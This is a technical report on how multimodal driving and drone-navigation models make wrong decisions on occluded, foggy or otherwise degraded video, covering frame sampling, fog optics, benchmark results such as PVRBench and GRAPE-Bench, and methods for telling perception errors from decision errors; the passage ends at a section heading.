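# Wrong driving and navigation decisions by multimodal models under occlusion and bad weather, and how to diagnose them

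## How a multimodal model turns a video into a driving or navigation decision

Multimodal models are machine-learning models that take in more than one kind of data, such as video and text. A vision-language model (VLM) takes in images or video and a written question, and outputs a written answer. A vision-language-action model (VLA) also outputs motion, usually a planned path for a vehicle or robot. Engineers use both to decide what a car, drone or robot should do next, such as whether to turn at a junction or how hard to brake behind a truck.

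Outdoors, a parked van or a smear of mud often hides part of the scene from the camera (occlusion), and fog, rain, snow, darkness or blur often makes the rest harder to see. In this report, degraded video means video that has lost information in any of these ways. *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?* (He, Boo and Yoon, 2026) introduces PVRBench, a benchmark made by adding such degradation to more than 9,000 videos. Every model tested answered fewer questions correctly on the degraded videos than on clean ones, and some of the errors were a "Turn Left" or "Turn Right" where the right answer was to go ahead. Diagnosing such an error means finding the step where it arose.

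### From frames to an answer

A model might be given a 52-second drone video of a city and a multiple-choice question about the drone's next move. That is the median video length in one of the two collections behind PVRBench. At 24 to 30 frames a second, the video has about 1,250 to 1,560 frames, but the model receives very few of them. In tests by He and colleagues, most models received 32 frames, a few received 16 and one received 64. If 32 frames are evenly spaced, they are about 1.6 seconds apart, and the model never sees a signal that flashes between two of them. Other systems sample a set number of frames per second. According to the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), that model takes one frame a second by default, or two where timing matters, and fewer when a long video would exceed a fixed limit.

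The chosen frames go to a vision encoder, a neural network that converts pixels into lists of numbers. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical design. The software resizes each frame so that its sides are multiples of 28 pixels, cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and groups consecutive frames in pairs. After encoding, a small network merges each block of four neighbouring patches into one visual token. A token is the unit a language model works on; in text it is a word or a piece of one. Each visual token therefore covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels across two frames. In *The Potential and Limitations of Vision-Language Models for Human Motion Understanding* (2025), a study of stroke rehabilitation, eight frames of 704 by 1,088 pixels produce 15,600 patches, which become 3,900 tokens.

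That compression makes distant objects harder to detect. He and colleagues ran their 32-frame tests at a resolution equivalent to 448 by 448 pixels. With a camera that covers 90 degrees from side to side, a car 1.8 metres wide and 50 metres away would span about 8 pixels of the image's width, less than a third of the width of one token, and its brake lights would be even smaller.

The language model then receives the visual tokens and the question as one sequence. It computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. In a multiple-choice test, the decision is the option whose letter or words the software picks. The probabilities depend on the question's wording and the model's training as well as the video, and the video is not guaranteed to have the most influence. Researchers use the term "language prior" for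 what a model would tend to answer without the video. The newer models in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) keep the same three parts (encoder, merger, language model) and add a text timestamp to each group of frames.

### From an answer to a path

A VLA adds one more component after the language model. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traces how this works in the released code of Alpamayo 1, a driving VLA from NVIDIA. Its inputs are the four latest frames from each of four cameras, taken at ten frames a second, plus a short text prompt and the car's own positions over the past 1.6 seconds. The language model first writes a short piece of reasoning. An action decoder then starts from a random sequence of accelerations and curvatures (how sharply the path bends) and corrects the whole sequence in ten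 passes. The finished sequence has 64 steps of a tenth of a second each, and a simple model of vehicle motion converts it into a path for the next 6.4 seconds. NVIDIA's own paper, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), explains that the decoder predicts acceleration and curvature because training directly on positions was sensitive to sensor noise.

On each pass, the action decoder uses the language model's stored internal state for every token so far, including those for the images and the written reasoning. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes the same link layer by layer. Jeon and colleagues found no separate interface between the reasoning and action parts. A fogged image can therefore, in principle, change the planned path without changing the written reasoning.

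Engineers score such paths in two ways. Open-loop testing compares the plan with a recording of what a driver did, for example by the average distance between planned and recorded positions. The plan has no effect on the next frames, which come from the recording. In closed-loop testing, the plan moves the vehicle, usually in a simulator, and so changes what the cameras pick up next. A small steering error can grow because it leads the model to views that were rare in its training data. Errors can also shrink, since creeping forward in fog gives the cameras a clearer view of whatever the model had missed. Closed-loop runs also let testers count events that a recording cannot supply, such as leaving the road. In simulation, NVIDIA measured a 35% lower rate of leaving the road for Alpamayo-R1 than for a version that plans without written reasoning.

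### What occlusion and fog do to the frames

When an object blocks the camera's view, the frame contains no information about what is behind it, and no processing of that frame can recover it. *Hidden Hazards* (2026), a study of camera damage in driving VLAs, makes this point about contrast enhancement and inpainting (software that fills a gap with invented texture), which can at best produce a plausible surface. An occluder can hide a pedestrian five metres away as completely as a building two hundred metres away.

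Fog works by distance, and it fades things gradually. Synthetic fog in driving research has followed one optical formula at least since *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017):

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here I is the brightness the camera records at a pixel, and J is the brightness it would record in clear air. A is the brightness of the lit fog. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that gets through, and d is the distance to the object in metres. The attenuation coefficient β is larger in thicker fog. As d grows, t falls towards zero and every pixel approaches the same grey, A.

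Fog multiplies the contrast between two objects at the same distance by t. Suppose a dark tyre and the pale road beside it have clear-air brightnesses J₁ and J₂. Fog scales both brightnesses by t and adds the same A(1 − t) to each. The added term cancels when one is subtracted from the other, leaving a difference of (J₁ − J₂)·t.

Calculating β from a weather report requires a definition of visibility. *Measurement of Visibility*, by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), traces the classic definition to the meteorologist Koschmieder, who proposed in 1924 that an observer can no longer see a black object against the horizon when its contrast falls to 2%. At a visibility of 100 metres, β is therefore ln(1/0.02)/100, or about 0.039 per metre. An object 50 metres away then keeps exp(−0.039 × 50), or about 14%, of its contrast.

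The WMO's official measure, the meteorological optical range, uses 5% instead. With that threshold, the same "100 metres" means a β of about 0.030, and the object at 50 metres keeps 22%. Most recent fog datasets for driving use the 5% threshold, including *FogDrive* (2026) and the fog pipeline in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026). Comparing two studies at "100 metres" therefore requires checking which threshold each one used.

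| Distance to object | Contrast left, 2% threshold | Contrast left, 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 68% | 74% |
| 25 m | 38% | 47% |
| 50 m | 14% | 22% |
| 75 m | 5% | 11% |
| 100 m | 2% | 5% |

*Contrast remaining in uniform fog with a stated visibility of 100 metres.*

With 14 per cent of the contrast left, a difference of 100 levels on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255 shrinks to 14. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) treats random noise with a standard deviation of 10 as typical of a camera sensor, so at 50 metres the signal in a single pixel is only a little larger than the noise. The cue is still in the frames, but a given model may not detect it. The formula assumes that the fog is uniform, and WMO advises more care with visibility figures when rain or snow is the cause.

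### Why several frames can restore what one frame hides

Video has an advantage over a photograph here because the camera and the things in front of it move. A pedestrian now hidden by a passing van may have been visible two seconds ago. *Hidden Hazards* observes that in a camera-only system, the hidden hazard appears only in earlier frames. Movement helps in fog too. A car travelling at 10 metres a second towards a stationary obstacle closes the gap from 50 to 20 metres in three seconds, and under the 2% threshold the obstacle's contrast rises from 14% to 46%.

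How much this helps depends on how far back the frames reach. Alpamayo 1's four frames per camera span only 0.3 seconds, so a cyclist who has been behind a truck for a second is missing from all of them. The drone clip's 32 frames cover nearly a minute but are more than a second apart.

A model must also carry information forward from earlier frames. *BeyondSight* (Papais et al., 2026) shows a case in which SparseDrive, a driving planner, dropped a road user from its record of the scene as soon as another vehicle fully hid it, then planned a path across that road user's future track. The paper's own system kept an estimate of the hidden road user in memory and left more room. VLMs have a similar weakness. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026) tests whether models can follow a hidden object while containers swap places. Models that answered directly stayed near 33%,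 the rate expected from guessing. Claude Opus 5.5, which writes out the object's position as it goes, solved games with five swaps but fell to 34% with sixteen. Streets are easier in one respect, because cars and people seldom look identical. He and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose under every type of degradation when they went from 16 frames to 64.

### Four places where a wrong answer can arise

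When the car ahead brakes in fog, a model might output "keep lane" instead of the correct answer, "slow down". Priyadershi and Frtunikj use a similar hypothetical case, in which the model loses track of the lead vehicle and produces an explanation that the road ahead is clear. At least four different faults could lead to the "keep lane" answer.

The frames may not contain the evidence, for example because a truck blocked the view throughout or the brake lights came on between two sampled frames. Nobody could justify "slow down *because the car is braking*" from those frames, so the fault lies with the footage, the sampling or the question. The model should then abstain (decline to answer) or, on a real road, act cautiously. Anyone checking for missing evidence has to use the same frames at the same resolution as the model received, because the full video at full resolution sometimes shows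 a cue that the model never got.

The model may fail to detect a cue that is present in the video, which is a perception error. The brake lights are in the pixels at 14% of their normal contrast, but nothing in the model's internal state distinguishes them from grey road. Small, distant and low-contrast objects are probably the most prone to this error.

The model can also detect a cue but not use it. For example, it may output "keep lane" even though it would report a braking car ahead if asked directly. This is a decision error, and better image processing would do little to fix it because the model had already detected the braking car.

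Finally, a model may give the same default answer whatever the scene shows, and training data often encourages this. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) found that in a widely used set of driving questions, "go straight" was the labelled answer to about 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the vehicle's own future movement. A model that always gave that answer would look competent. It would also be right on many foggy clips without using the video, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model saw the scene.

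The faults can combine, most plausibly when a cue is too faint to counter a strong default. He et al. point out that the field has lacked tools to tell perceptual failures from fragile reasoning. The model's answer alone doesn't show which of the four faults caused it, so separating them takes further tests on the same clip.

### Comparing clean and degraded runs

Most of those tests start from a clean-degraded pair, which is the same clip and question with and without the degradation. If the model also fails on the clean clip, the degradation probably didn't cause the failure. FogDrive provides every frame in a clear version and at three densities of fog. Priyadershi and Frtunikj ran Alpamayo on 1,996 driving scenes, first clean and then under eight kinds of degradation. They reset the random seed before each run because Alpamayo's output is partly random, and some answers would otherwise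 differ between two runs on identical video.

Comparing a model's answers to the same questions on clean and degraded video shows how many answers changed in each direction, which average accuracy does not. Degradation turns some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, and the fall in accuracy is only the difference between the two. On PVRBench, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.51 on clean video and 0.33 on degraded video. That could mean that 18 of every 100 answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way, or that 25 went from right to wrong and 7 from wrong to right. There would be 18 failures to diagnose in the first case and 25 in the second.

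The same fall can also sound large or moderate depending on the unit. A drop from 0.51 to 0.33 is a loss of 18 percentage points, or 35% of the original score, which is the source of the "up to 35%" in He and colleagues' abstract. The unit can even change which of two models appears to degrade more. In their results, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL fell from 0.57 to 0.45, a loss of 12 points or 21%, while VideoChat2, a weaker model, fell from 0.34 to 0.25, a loss of 9 points or 26%. Qwen2.5-VL lost more points but a smaller share of its original score, and it remained far more accurate on degraded video.

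## Two wrong turns and how common such errors are

He et al. begin their paper with a figure showing two wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL. The model answers "Turn Left" when something blocks part of the camera's view and "Turn Right" when fog covers the scene. The correct answer in both cases is "Go Ahead". The paper uses these examples to motivate ROVA, a training method meant to prevent such errors.

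He and colleagues also show the picture on the project page. Both captions give the condition, the model's answer and the right answer, but not the wording of the question, the answer options or the size of the model. The size matters because the 72-billion-parameter version makes far fewer errors on degraded video than the 7-billion one. "Turn Left" may answer a type of drone question called Action Generation, in which the model must give the next control command, but this is a guess based only on the form of the answer.

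A later figure in the paper prints in full a question about whether an agent in heavy rain should move backward or turn left to reach a tower crane. The answer below it describes a flight from a park to a store, which belongs to the neighbouring example. According to the reasoning printed with that example, the crane is directly behind the agent, so the right answer is probably "backward". Someone seems to have swapped the texts during layout. Anyone who diagnoses an error from a published example should first check that the question, answer and reasoning belong together.

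### What two pictures leave open

Authors choose the pictures in a paper, so two failures could come from a model that fails on one clip in a thousand or on one in two. Finding the error rate requires counting errors over a set of clips that were not chosen because the model failed on them.

Without a run on the clean video, nobody can tell whether the degradation caused either error, but the benchmark averages give a rough range for how often the model could have answered the clean version. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scores 0.51 on clean video and 0.33 on degraded video, which means 51 and 33 right answers per 100. If both scores cover the same questions, the model answered at least 18 of the 67 questions it got wrong on degraded video correctly on clean video, because that is the net fall. The most it could have answered correctly is 51, because it had only 51 right answers to lose.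 So between 27% and 76% of its errors on degraded video were on questions it got right on clean video. He and colleagues may have checked this for their two clips, but the captions report no answers for the clean versions.

*GWMDriveVLA* (2026), a benchmark for driving VLAs, shows six failures from three scenes selected by a fixed rule. The rule required a model called ReCogDrive-8B RL to score at least 90 out of 100 for its planned path on the clean input, and at most 50 under two or more of four kinds of corruption. In all six failures, the model's planned path leads to a collision. Since its plan on the clean input was good, the corruption is the likely cause. The rule also required a second model, DriveBase+, to score at least 90 on every version of the scene, which suggests that the degraded frames still contained enough information for a safe plan. The six failures don't show how common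 such errors are, because the rule selects scenes where one model fails and the other doesn't.

The "Turn Left" and "Turn Right" pictures don't show which stage failed either. He and colleagues write in the caption that such perturbations "mislead reasoning", which suggests a decision error. But missing evidence, a perception error or a default answer could each produce the same wrong turn. Telling these causes apart requires the clip itself, and in April 2026 the paper's page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, had no linked dataset.

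### What PVRBench contains

PVRBench is an attempt to count such errors. It has over 51,000 questions on more than 9,000 videos, but those videos come from only 1,835 originals in two existing collections: 1,547 drone clips from *UrbanVideo-Bench* (2025) and 288 indoor videos from VSI-Bench. Each original therefore probably appears in about five versions, which would fit one clean copy and one copy for each of the four groups of degradation.

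The four groups cover twelve types of degradation:

- Lighting: dusk, night, overexposure and shadow.
- Camera motion: translation, zoom and rotation.
- Occlusion: static and dynamic.
- Weather: fog, rain and snow.

PVRBench's source footage comes from drones and indoor walks, with none from cars. Pilots filmed some of the drone clips over Shenzhen and Zhaoqing in southern China, and the rest come from two flight simulators, one modelled on Beijing. The indoor videos, which other researchers recorded to build 3D scans, are walks through rooms such as living rooms, kitchens and offices. A drone that turns left by mistake doesn't leave a lane or face oncoming traffic, and its camera can tilt straight down. PVRBench therefore tests navigation much more than road driving, and its error rates may not carry over to a car at a junction.

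Only about one in eight PVRBench questions is about the next action, so a fall in the benchmark's average accuracy mostly reflects the other questions. Action Generation makes up 22.7% of the roughly 6,000 drone questions. Others are about where a landmark is relative to the drone, or how far along its route the drone has got. Of the roughly 5,000 indoor questions from VSI-Bench, half are about an object's size or a distance, about 22% are about an object's direction, and only 2.7% are about a route.

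### Accuracy with and without degradation

The table gives the share of questions that nine of the sixteen models answered correctly, before any training with ROVA.

| Model | Clean | Lighting | Occlusion | Camera shake | Weather | Degraded average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Video-R1 72B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
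| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Embodied-R 7B | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-VL 13B | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

*Answer accuracy on PVRBench. Weather pools fog, rain and snow.*

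All sixteen models in the paper score lowest under occlusion. On the project page, GPT-4o scores lowest under the lighting condition, but several of its figures there differ from the paper's. Under occlusion, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL loses 23 points, or 45% of its clean score, and Gemini-3-Pro loses 10 points, or 16%. The "up to 35%" in the abstract is an average over the four conditions, so it understates the loss under occlusion, the condition that produced "Turn Left".

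Occlusion probably lowers scores the most because the model can't see anything behind the occluder, so some of the lost points may come from questions that nobody could answer from the remaining frames. He and colleagues designed the degradation to keep questions answerable, but report that very strong degradation made some training examples unanswerable.

The nearest figure for the "Turn Right" case is for weather, where the same model falls from 0.51 to 0.34. The paper gives no separate result for fog, so it's unclear whether fog is worse than rain or snow.

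The clean baseline is uncertain because He and colleagues report two values for the original accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, 0.51 in the main table and 0.43 in a table on training costs. If 0.43 is correct, the average loss is 10 points instead of 18. The ranking of the conditions is the same either way.

These models are also older. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open models, many of them newer, and found losses of 7.8 to 11.4 points on a different set of degraded videos.

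A second experiment supports the result on occlusion. In *Confidence-Aware Tool Orchestration for Robust Video Understanding*, He, Choi and Yoon (2026) tested models on 1,028 drone questions of four types, with five kinds of degradation that included occlusion but not fog. They degraded only 40% to 60% of the frames in each video, to imitate a fault that comes and goes. Occlusion again gave the lowest score for every model. GPT-4o's score fell from 37.4% to 30.8%, and that of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL from 26.9% to 14.6%. About half of the frames were untouched, so much of the evidence was probably still available, but models evidently don't always use it.

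The 14.6% is also below chance if most of the questions have four options, since guessing would then score about 25%. Over 1,028 questions, a shortfall of ten points is very unlikely to be bad luck. The model may favour one option that is seldom right, or it may often write replies that the scoring software can't match to any option. Reading a few dozen of the raw replies would show which is happening, and is a sensible first step whenever a model scores below chance.

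### Questions about the next move

These accuracies don't measure how often models make wrong turns. A wrong answer on PVRBench may be a bad estimate of a table's width, and even a wrong action may be "hover" when the right one was "ascend". He and colleagues show accuracy by task only in radar charts. He, Choi and Yoon publish numbers by task, but for most models only on clean video.

| Model | Next action (drone) | Direction of an object (indoor) | Route (indoor) |
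|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 37.7% | 29.0% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o | 33.8% | 41.3% | 31.5% |
| OpenAI o1 | 28.0% | 35.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 27.8% | 39.7% | 48.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 23.5% | 34.5% | 52.4% |

*Accuracy on clean video for three types of question about movement and direction.*

All five models choose the wrong next action on most clean drone videos. Gemini-2.5-Pro has the highest average of the five across all eight tasks, at 46.2%, but the lowest score on choosing actions, so a high overall score doesn't reliably show that a model will choose the right action. The route column is less reliable than the other two because VSI-Bench has only about 135 route questions, and differences of a few points there could be due to chance.

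These clean results bear on the "Turn Left" picture. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL has 27.8% accuracy on clean video, so it gets about 72 of every 100 action questions wrong. If degradation doesn't raise its accuracy, it gets at least 72 wrong on the degraded videos too, and it can have answered at most 28 of those correctly on the clean ones. So at least 61% of its wrong actions on degraded video would be wrong on clean video too. The exact share depends on the test set-up, since the same model scores considerably higher on clean video in the PVRBench paper. But for this kind of question, if the model is wrong on a clip with fog or an occluder, it is more likely than not to be wrong on the clean clip too, unless someone has run the clean clip and found otherwise.

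He, Choi and Yoon report accuracy on action questions about degraded video only for their own system, which rates the quality of each frame and discards the worst. Degradation lowered its accuracy on these questions by 2.7 points, from 47.6% to 44.9%, and its accuracy on landmark positions by 5.3 points. This is weak evidence that degradation affects choosing an action less than locating things, because it comes from a single system built to avoid bad frames. An ordinary VLM may behave differently.

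Measuring the rate of wrong turns would require a table comparing the model's answers with the correct answers, for direction questions only, on clean and degraded versions of the same clips. The table would also show whether the errors favor one direction. If "Turn Left" replaces "Go Ahead" under occlusion much more often than "Turn Right" does, the model may default to "Turn Left", or the occluders may tend to be on one side of the frame.

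### Other wrong directions

He, Choi and Yoon describe one case in more detail than the two pictures provide. A delivery drone approaches power lines at night. The model receives 20 noisy frames, six of which also have heavy motion blur, and must choose what the drone should do next to continue safely: ascend over the wires, descend below them, turn right, or hover. The right answer is to ascend, because there is open sky above and forest below. A standard VLM chose to descend and gave the reason "Going down often helps avoid wires in urban scenes."

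The paper attributes the power-line error to the blur, which hid the trees and made the air below the wires look clear. That would make it a perception error. But the model's explanation suggests a different cause, because it is a rule of thumb that mentions nothing in the video, even though the drone was over forest. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026), a study of driving questions, found this pattern more widely. Explanations for right answers referred to things visible in the scene, while those for wrong answers consisted mostly of generic safety rules and invented details. Models wrote the same kind of explanation when they received no image. Testing the model on the clean clip would help decide between the two accounts, because if it still chose to descend with the trees in plain view, the blur would not be the cause.

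Another case by the same authors looks more like a perception error. A VLM had to list four landmarks in the order a drone passed them on a city flight, and it put a river fountain before a cathedral when the cathedral came first. It reported "bright flashes and what looks like water" in frames where headlights shone on wet pavement, so it appears to have mistaken the reflections for the fountain.

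Road cases that include a clean input for comparison come mainly from tests of planned paths. *GWMDriveVLA* tests one scene at increasing levels of blur. A comparison model's plan scores 94 on the clean input and 86 at a blur radius of 5, but at a radius of 6 the planned path leaves the drivable area. In another scene at the same blur, three of the four paths shown cut the corner of a turn and leave the drivable area, while the fourth, from DriveBase+, follows the turn. The first scene suggests that a decision can stay nearly unchanged as the view gets worse and then fail after a small further increase in blur. A test at a single strength of blur or fog could miss the point of failure.

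Current models also choose wrong directions when no fog or occlusion is reported. In *DrivingBench* (2026), VLMs drove a real Toyota Corolla around a course marked with cones, with a human operator ready to brake. On one attempt, Anthropic's Fable mistook a diagonal line of cones on the left edge of the lane for the right edge, because it treated cone colour as a sign of which side a cone marked. By that account, the model detected the cones but misinterpreted them, so clearer images would not have helped. If this had happened in rain, an investigator could easily have blamed the rain.

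Other failures on the course involved the timing or strength of the steering. OpenAI's Astra sped up before a right turn and commanded full right steering too late to make it. Fable, on a later attempt, chose the correct side but commanded only 30% steering where the bend needed much more, and the operator had to brake. With OpenAI's Sol, the car's response was partly at fault. Two seconds after one steering command, the measured steering was still about 1%, and the car went almost straight on. A video of that run would show only that the car missed the turn, so the logged commands have to be compared with the measured steering to see that the model had commanded it.

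## Making or collecting the degraded footage

To find out why a model answers "Turn Left" when something blocks its view, a tester needs degraded footage. The tester can use software to add fog or an occluder to clean video (synthetic degradation), or use video recorded in real fog or behind a real truck (natural degradation).

Adding synthetic fog or an occluding object to clean footage produces a clean and a degraded version of the same clip, so a tester can trace a change in the model's answer to the degradation. The tester can also thicken the fog or move the object and run the clip again.

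However, software reproduces only the effects that someone programmed. Real rain also brings spray from trucks, moving wipers and drivers who slow down. In GRAPE-Bench, a benchmark from November 2026, He, Zhang and colleagues render synthetic snow as flakes in the air but leave the ground bare. Lane markings that real snow would bury stay visible, which matters when the question is where to turn.

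Natural footage has all of these effects, but there is usually no matching footage of the same scenes in clear weather. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly in real snow, it might have scored 82% or 95% on those scenes in clear weather, so nobody can tell how much the snow lowered its accuracy. Driving the route again on a clear day gives a partial match. Questions about a junction's layout keep the same answers, but the traffic is different, so the answer to whether the car should brake may change.

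Some natural collections also consist of still images. *AD2-Bench* (2025) has 10,000 real road images taken in bad weather and complex scenes, with 70,000 question-answer pairs that experts annotated by hand. Still images can test whether a model finds a sign in the rain, but they don't show motion, so they can't test whether it detects a cyclist drifting into the lane.

### Fog that depends on distance

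Fog obscures distant objects more than near ones, so adding realistic synthetic fog requires knowing the distance at every pixel. A simulator provides exact distances. For recorded video, they have to be estimated using a laser scanner, a pair of cameras or a depth-estimation network.

Many testers add fog without adjusting it for distance. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) blends each image with a smooth random pattern of bright haze. The opacity is between 0.4 and 0.8, so between 20% and 60% of the original contrast remains, regardless of distance. In real fog with a visibility of 100 metres (the distance at which 5% of contrast remains), a car 10 metres away keeps 74% of its contrast and one 75 metres away keeps 11%. A haze that leaves 40% everywhere hides the near car too much and the far car too little. A model might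 then miss a nearby pedestrian it would have detected in real fog, or read a distant sign that real fog would have hidden.

GRAPE-Bench's fog has a similar limitation. It consists of drifting patches of varying opacity plus reduced contrast, and the benchmark's other weather effects rely on rough assumptions about the scene instead of its reconstructed geometry.

### PVRBench's formula

PVRBench's published formula is further from the physics. He and colleagues write the degraded video as

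V′ = { f_π(t) ⊙ P_t }, with P_t = B_t ⊙ C_t

Here f is a frame, π is a random reordering of the frames, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. B marks each pixel as degraded (1) or clean (0), and C sets the effect's strength, between 0 and 1, at that pixel.

Multiplying pixel values by a number below 1 imitates dusk better than fog, because it can only darken a pixel, whereas fog also adds light. In fog that lets 14% of the light through and has a brightness of 200 itself, a tyre with a brightness of 20 becomes 175 and a road with a brightness of 120 becomes 189. Multiplying by 0.14 instead gives 3 and 17. The tyre and road differ by 14 levels in both images, but the fogged image is pale grey and the multiplied one is nearly black. The road is only 8% brighter than the tyre in the fogged image, while in the multiplied one it is still about six times as bright.

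Taken literally, the formula doesn't work, because a clean pixel has B = 0, so P = 0, and the multiplication turns it black. A mask of this kind also can't produce overexposure, which brightens pixels, or camera rotation, which moves them. The software must therefore do something else, and the formula is best read as a sketch. He and colleagues describe more realistic effects in the text, including occluders placed according to depth and weather adapted to the scene. Reproducing the fog in the "Turn Right" example requires the code and its settings.

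### Does PVRBench shuffle the test frames?

The π in the formula is potentially a bigger problem. When a drone turns left, buildings drift to the right across the frames. If the frames are in random order, two neighbouring frames are as likely to show a drift to the left as to the right, so the motion no longer distinguishes a left turn from a right turn. Forward and backward motion become just as hard to tell apart. A wrong turn on such a clip would therefore be weak evidence that fog caused the error.

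The paper is ambiguous on whether the benchmark videos are shuffled too. The formula appears in the training section, but the benchmark section cites it as the source of the test masks. Several details suggest that only the training videos are out of order. He and colleagues list shuffling as part of their training method and measure what it contributes. They fix the mask (P in the formula) for each test video, but their list of test effects doesn't include reordering. On the project page, they also call the perturbations "temporally coherent", which a shuffled video is not.

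So the test frames are probably in order, but the paper never says so explicitly. Playing a few of the degraded clips would show whether they are. If the frames are shuffled, part of the 18-point loss for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL would come from the shuffling, and a tester would also need to run the model on clean but shuffled frames to find out how much.

### Coherence and the position of the occluder

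The degradation also has to behave plausibly over time. Mud on the lens stays in the same place in the image, while a parked van moves across the image as the camera passes it. GRAPE-Bench keeps its simulated water drops fixed to the lens for the whole clip. Mammen and colleagues place two to four blurred ellipses at random in each image. Doing that separately for every frame of a video would make the ellipses jump around.

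Occluders that jump between frames make the test much easier. Suppose the occluders cover a fifth of the image and the cue is small. If they stay put and the cue hardly moves, they hide it for the whole clip about 20% of the time. If they take a new random position in each frame, the chance of hiding it in every frame is 0.2⁴, or about 1 in 600, for a four-frame clip and practically zero for a 32-frame clip.

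Coherence between frames matters less for effects that change quickly. When a model receives frames 1.6 seconds apart, no raindrop appears in two of them, so the path of each drop is irrelevant, but the density of the rain still has to stay steady.

Placing the occluder at random also makes wrong answers harder to interpret. It hides the cue in some clips and covers a patch of sky in others. The average loss combines both kinds of clip, but only the second kind can show that a model goes wrong while the evidence is visible. It is better to make two versions of each clip, one with the cue hidden and one with an equally large but irrelevant area hidden. What counts as the correct answer when the cue is hidden is a separate problem. A third version, with the occluder moved to the opposite side of the frame, shows whether the model simply steers away from whatever blocks its view.

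### How strong to make it

Testers often apply each effect at one fixed strength or at a random one. GRAPE-Bench uses a single setting for each type of degradation and lists this as a limitation. Mammen and colleagues draw a new random strength for each image. Locating an abrupt failure, like the one between two blur levels in GWMDriveVLA, requires testing the same clip at several strengths, which neither approach does.

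Studies should also report the strength of the degradation in a physical unit where possible. He et al. trained a model at perturbation intensities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and its accuracy on their validation set fell from 40.2% to 39.1% and then 36.8%. A reader can't convert an intensity of 0.7 into visibility in metres. Visibility with its contrast threshold, or the share of the image covered, would be comparable between studies.

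Saving the degraded video can degrade it further through compression. In GRAPE-Bench, heavy compression alone lowered models' scores by 11.0 points on average. That setting was deliberately harsh, but a tester who compares an original recording with a fogged copy that was compressed again is measuring the effects of both fog and compression. The clean copy used for comparison should go through the same software with the fog set to zero.

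### GRAPE-Bench: synthetic and natural footage side by side

GRAPE-Bench is useful because the same models answered questions on both synthetically and naturally degraded footage. Its synthetic set has 10,841 degraded videos, each with a clean version. About 3,000 are accident videos with added rain, snow, darkness or fog. The rest show daily life, with eight other effects such as a wet lens or defocus. The natural set has 572 driving clips: 190 in rain, 153 at night, 109 in snow, 100 in fog and 20 in other conditions.

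Every video has three multiple-choice questions. Level 1 is about an obvious object or event, such as whether the car stopped for a red light. Level 2 is about a detail or relation, such as how another vehicle moves relative to its lane. Level 3 requires combining several observations, often to get a count. Software generated and checked nearly all the synthetic questions, while human annotators wrote or revised the natural ones.

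The losses of 7.8 to 11.4 points that He, Zhang and colleagues found in 23 open models come from the synthetic set. Larger models were generally more accurate, but their losses weren't reliably smaller. In the Qwen3.5 family, the loss was 10.4 points for the 0.8-billion-parameter version, 11.3 for the 2-billion version and 7.9 for the 27-billion version.

| Degradation | Clean | Degraded | Loss | Loss, level 1 | Loss, level 3 |
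|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow (driving) | 70.9% | 61.4% | 9.5 | 13.9 | 6.7 |
| Rain (driving) | 72.0% | 63.2% | 8.9 | 12.2 | 7.0 |
| Fog (driving) | 72.3% | 63.6% | 8.7 | 11.4 | 7.2 |
| Night (driving) | 72.1% | 65.7% | 6.4 | 7.5 | 5.7 |
| Glass occlusion | 80.8% | 60.6% | 20.1 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Defocus | 81.6% | 67.5% | 14.1 | 17.5 | 10.6 |
| Low bitrate | 80.6% | 69.6% | 11.0 | 13.6 | 8.5 |
| Wet lens | 82.1% | 71.5% | 10.6 | 12.3 | 8.3 |
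| Underexposure | 80.7% | 71.1% | 9.6 | 11.8 | 7.4 |
| Motion blur | 80.6% | 73.5% | 7.1 | 7.8 | 5.6 |
| Overexposure | 81.6% | 75.9% | 5.7 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Bit errors | 80.7% | 76.4% | 4.4 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

*Mean accuracy of 23 open models on GRAPE-Bench's synthetic set, with losses in percentage points. Small mismatches are due to rounding.*

Glass occlusion, which imitates a smeared or partly covered pane, caused the largest loss in all 23 models. Occlusion was also the worst condition in PVRBench. Both results depend on how much the developers chose to cover, and a thinner smear might have caused a smaller loss than defocus.

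### When synthetic and natural tests disagree

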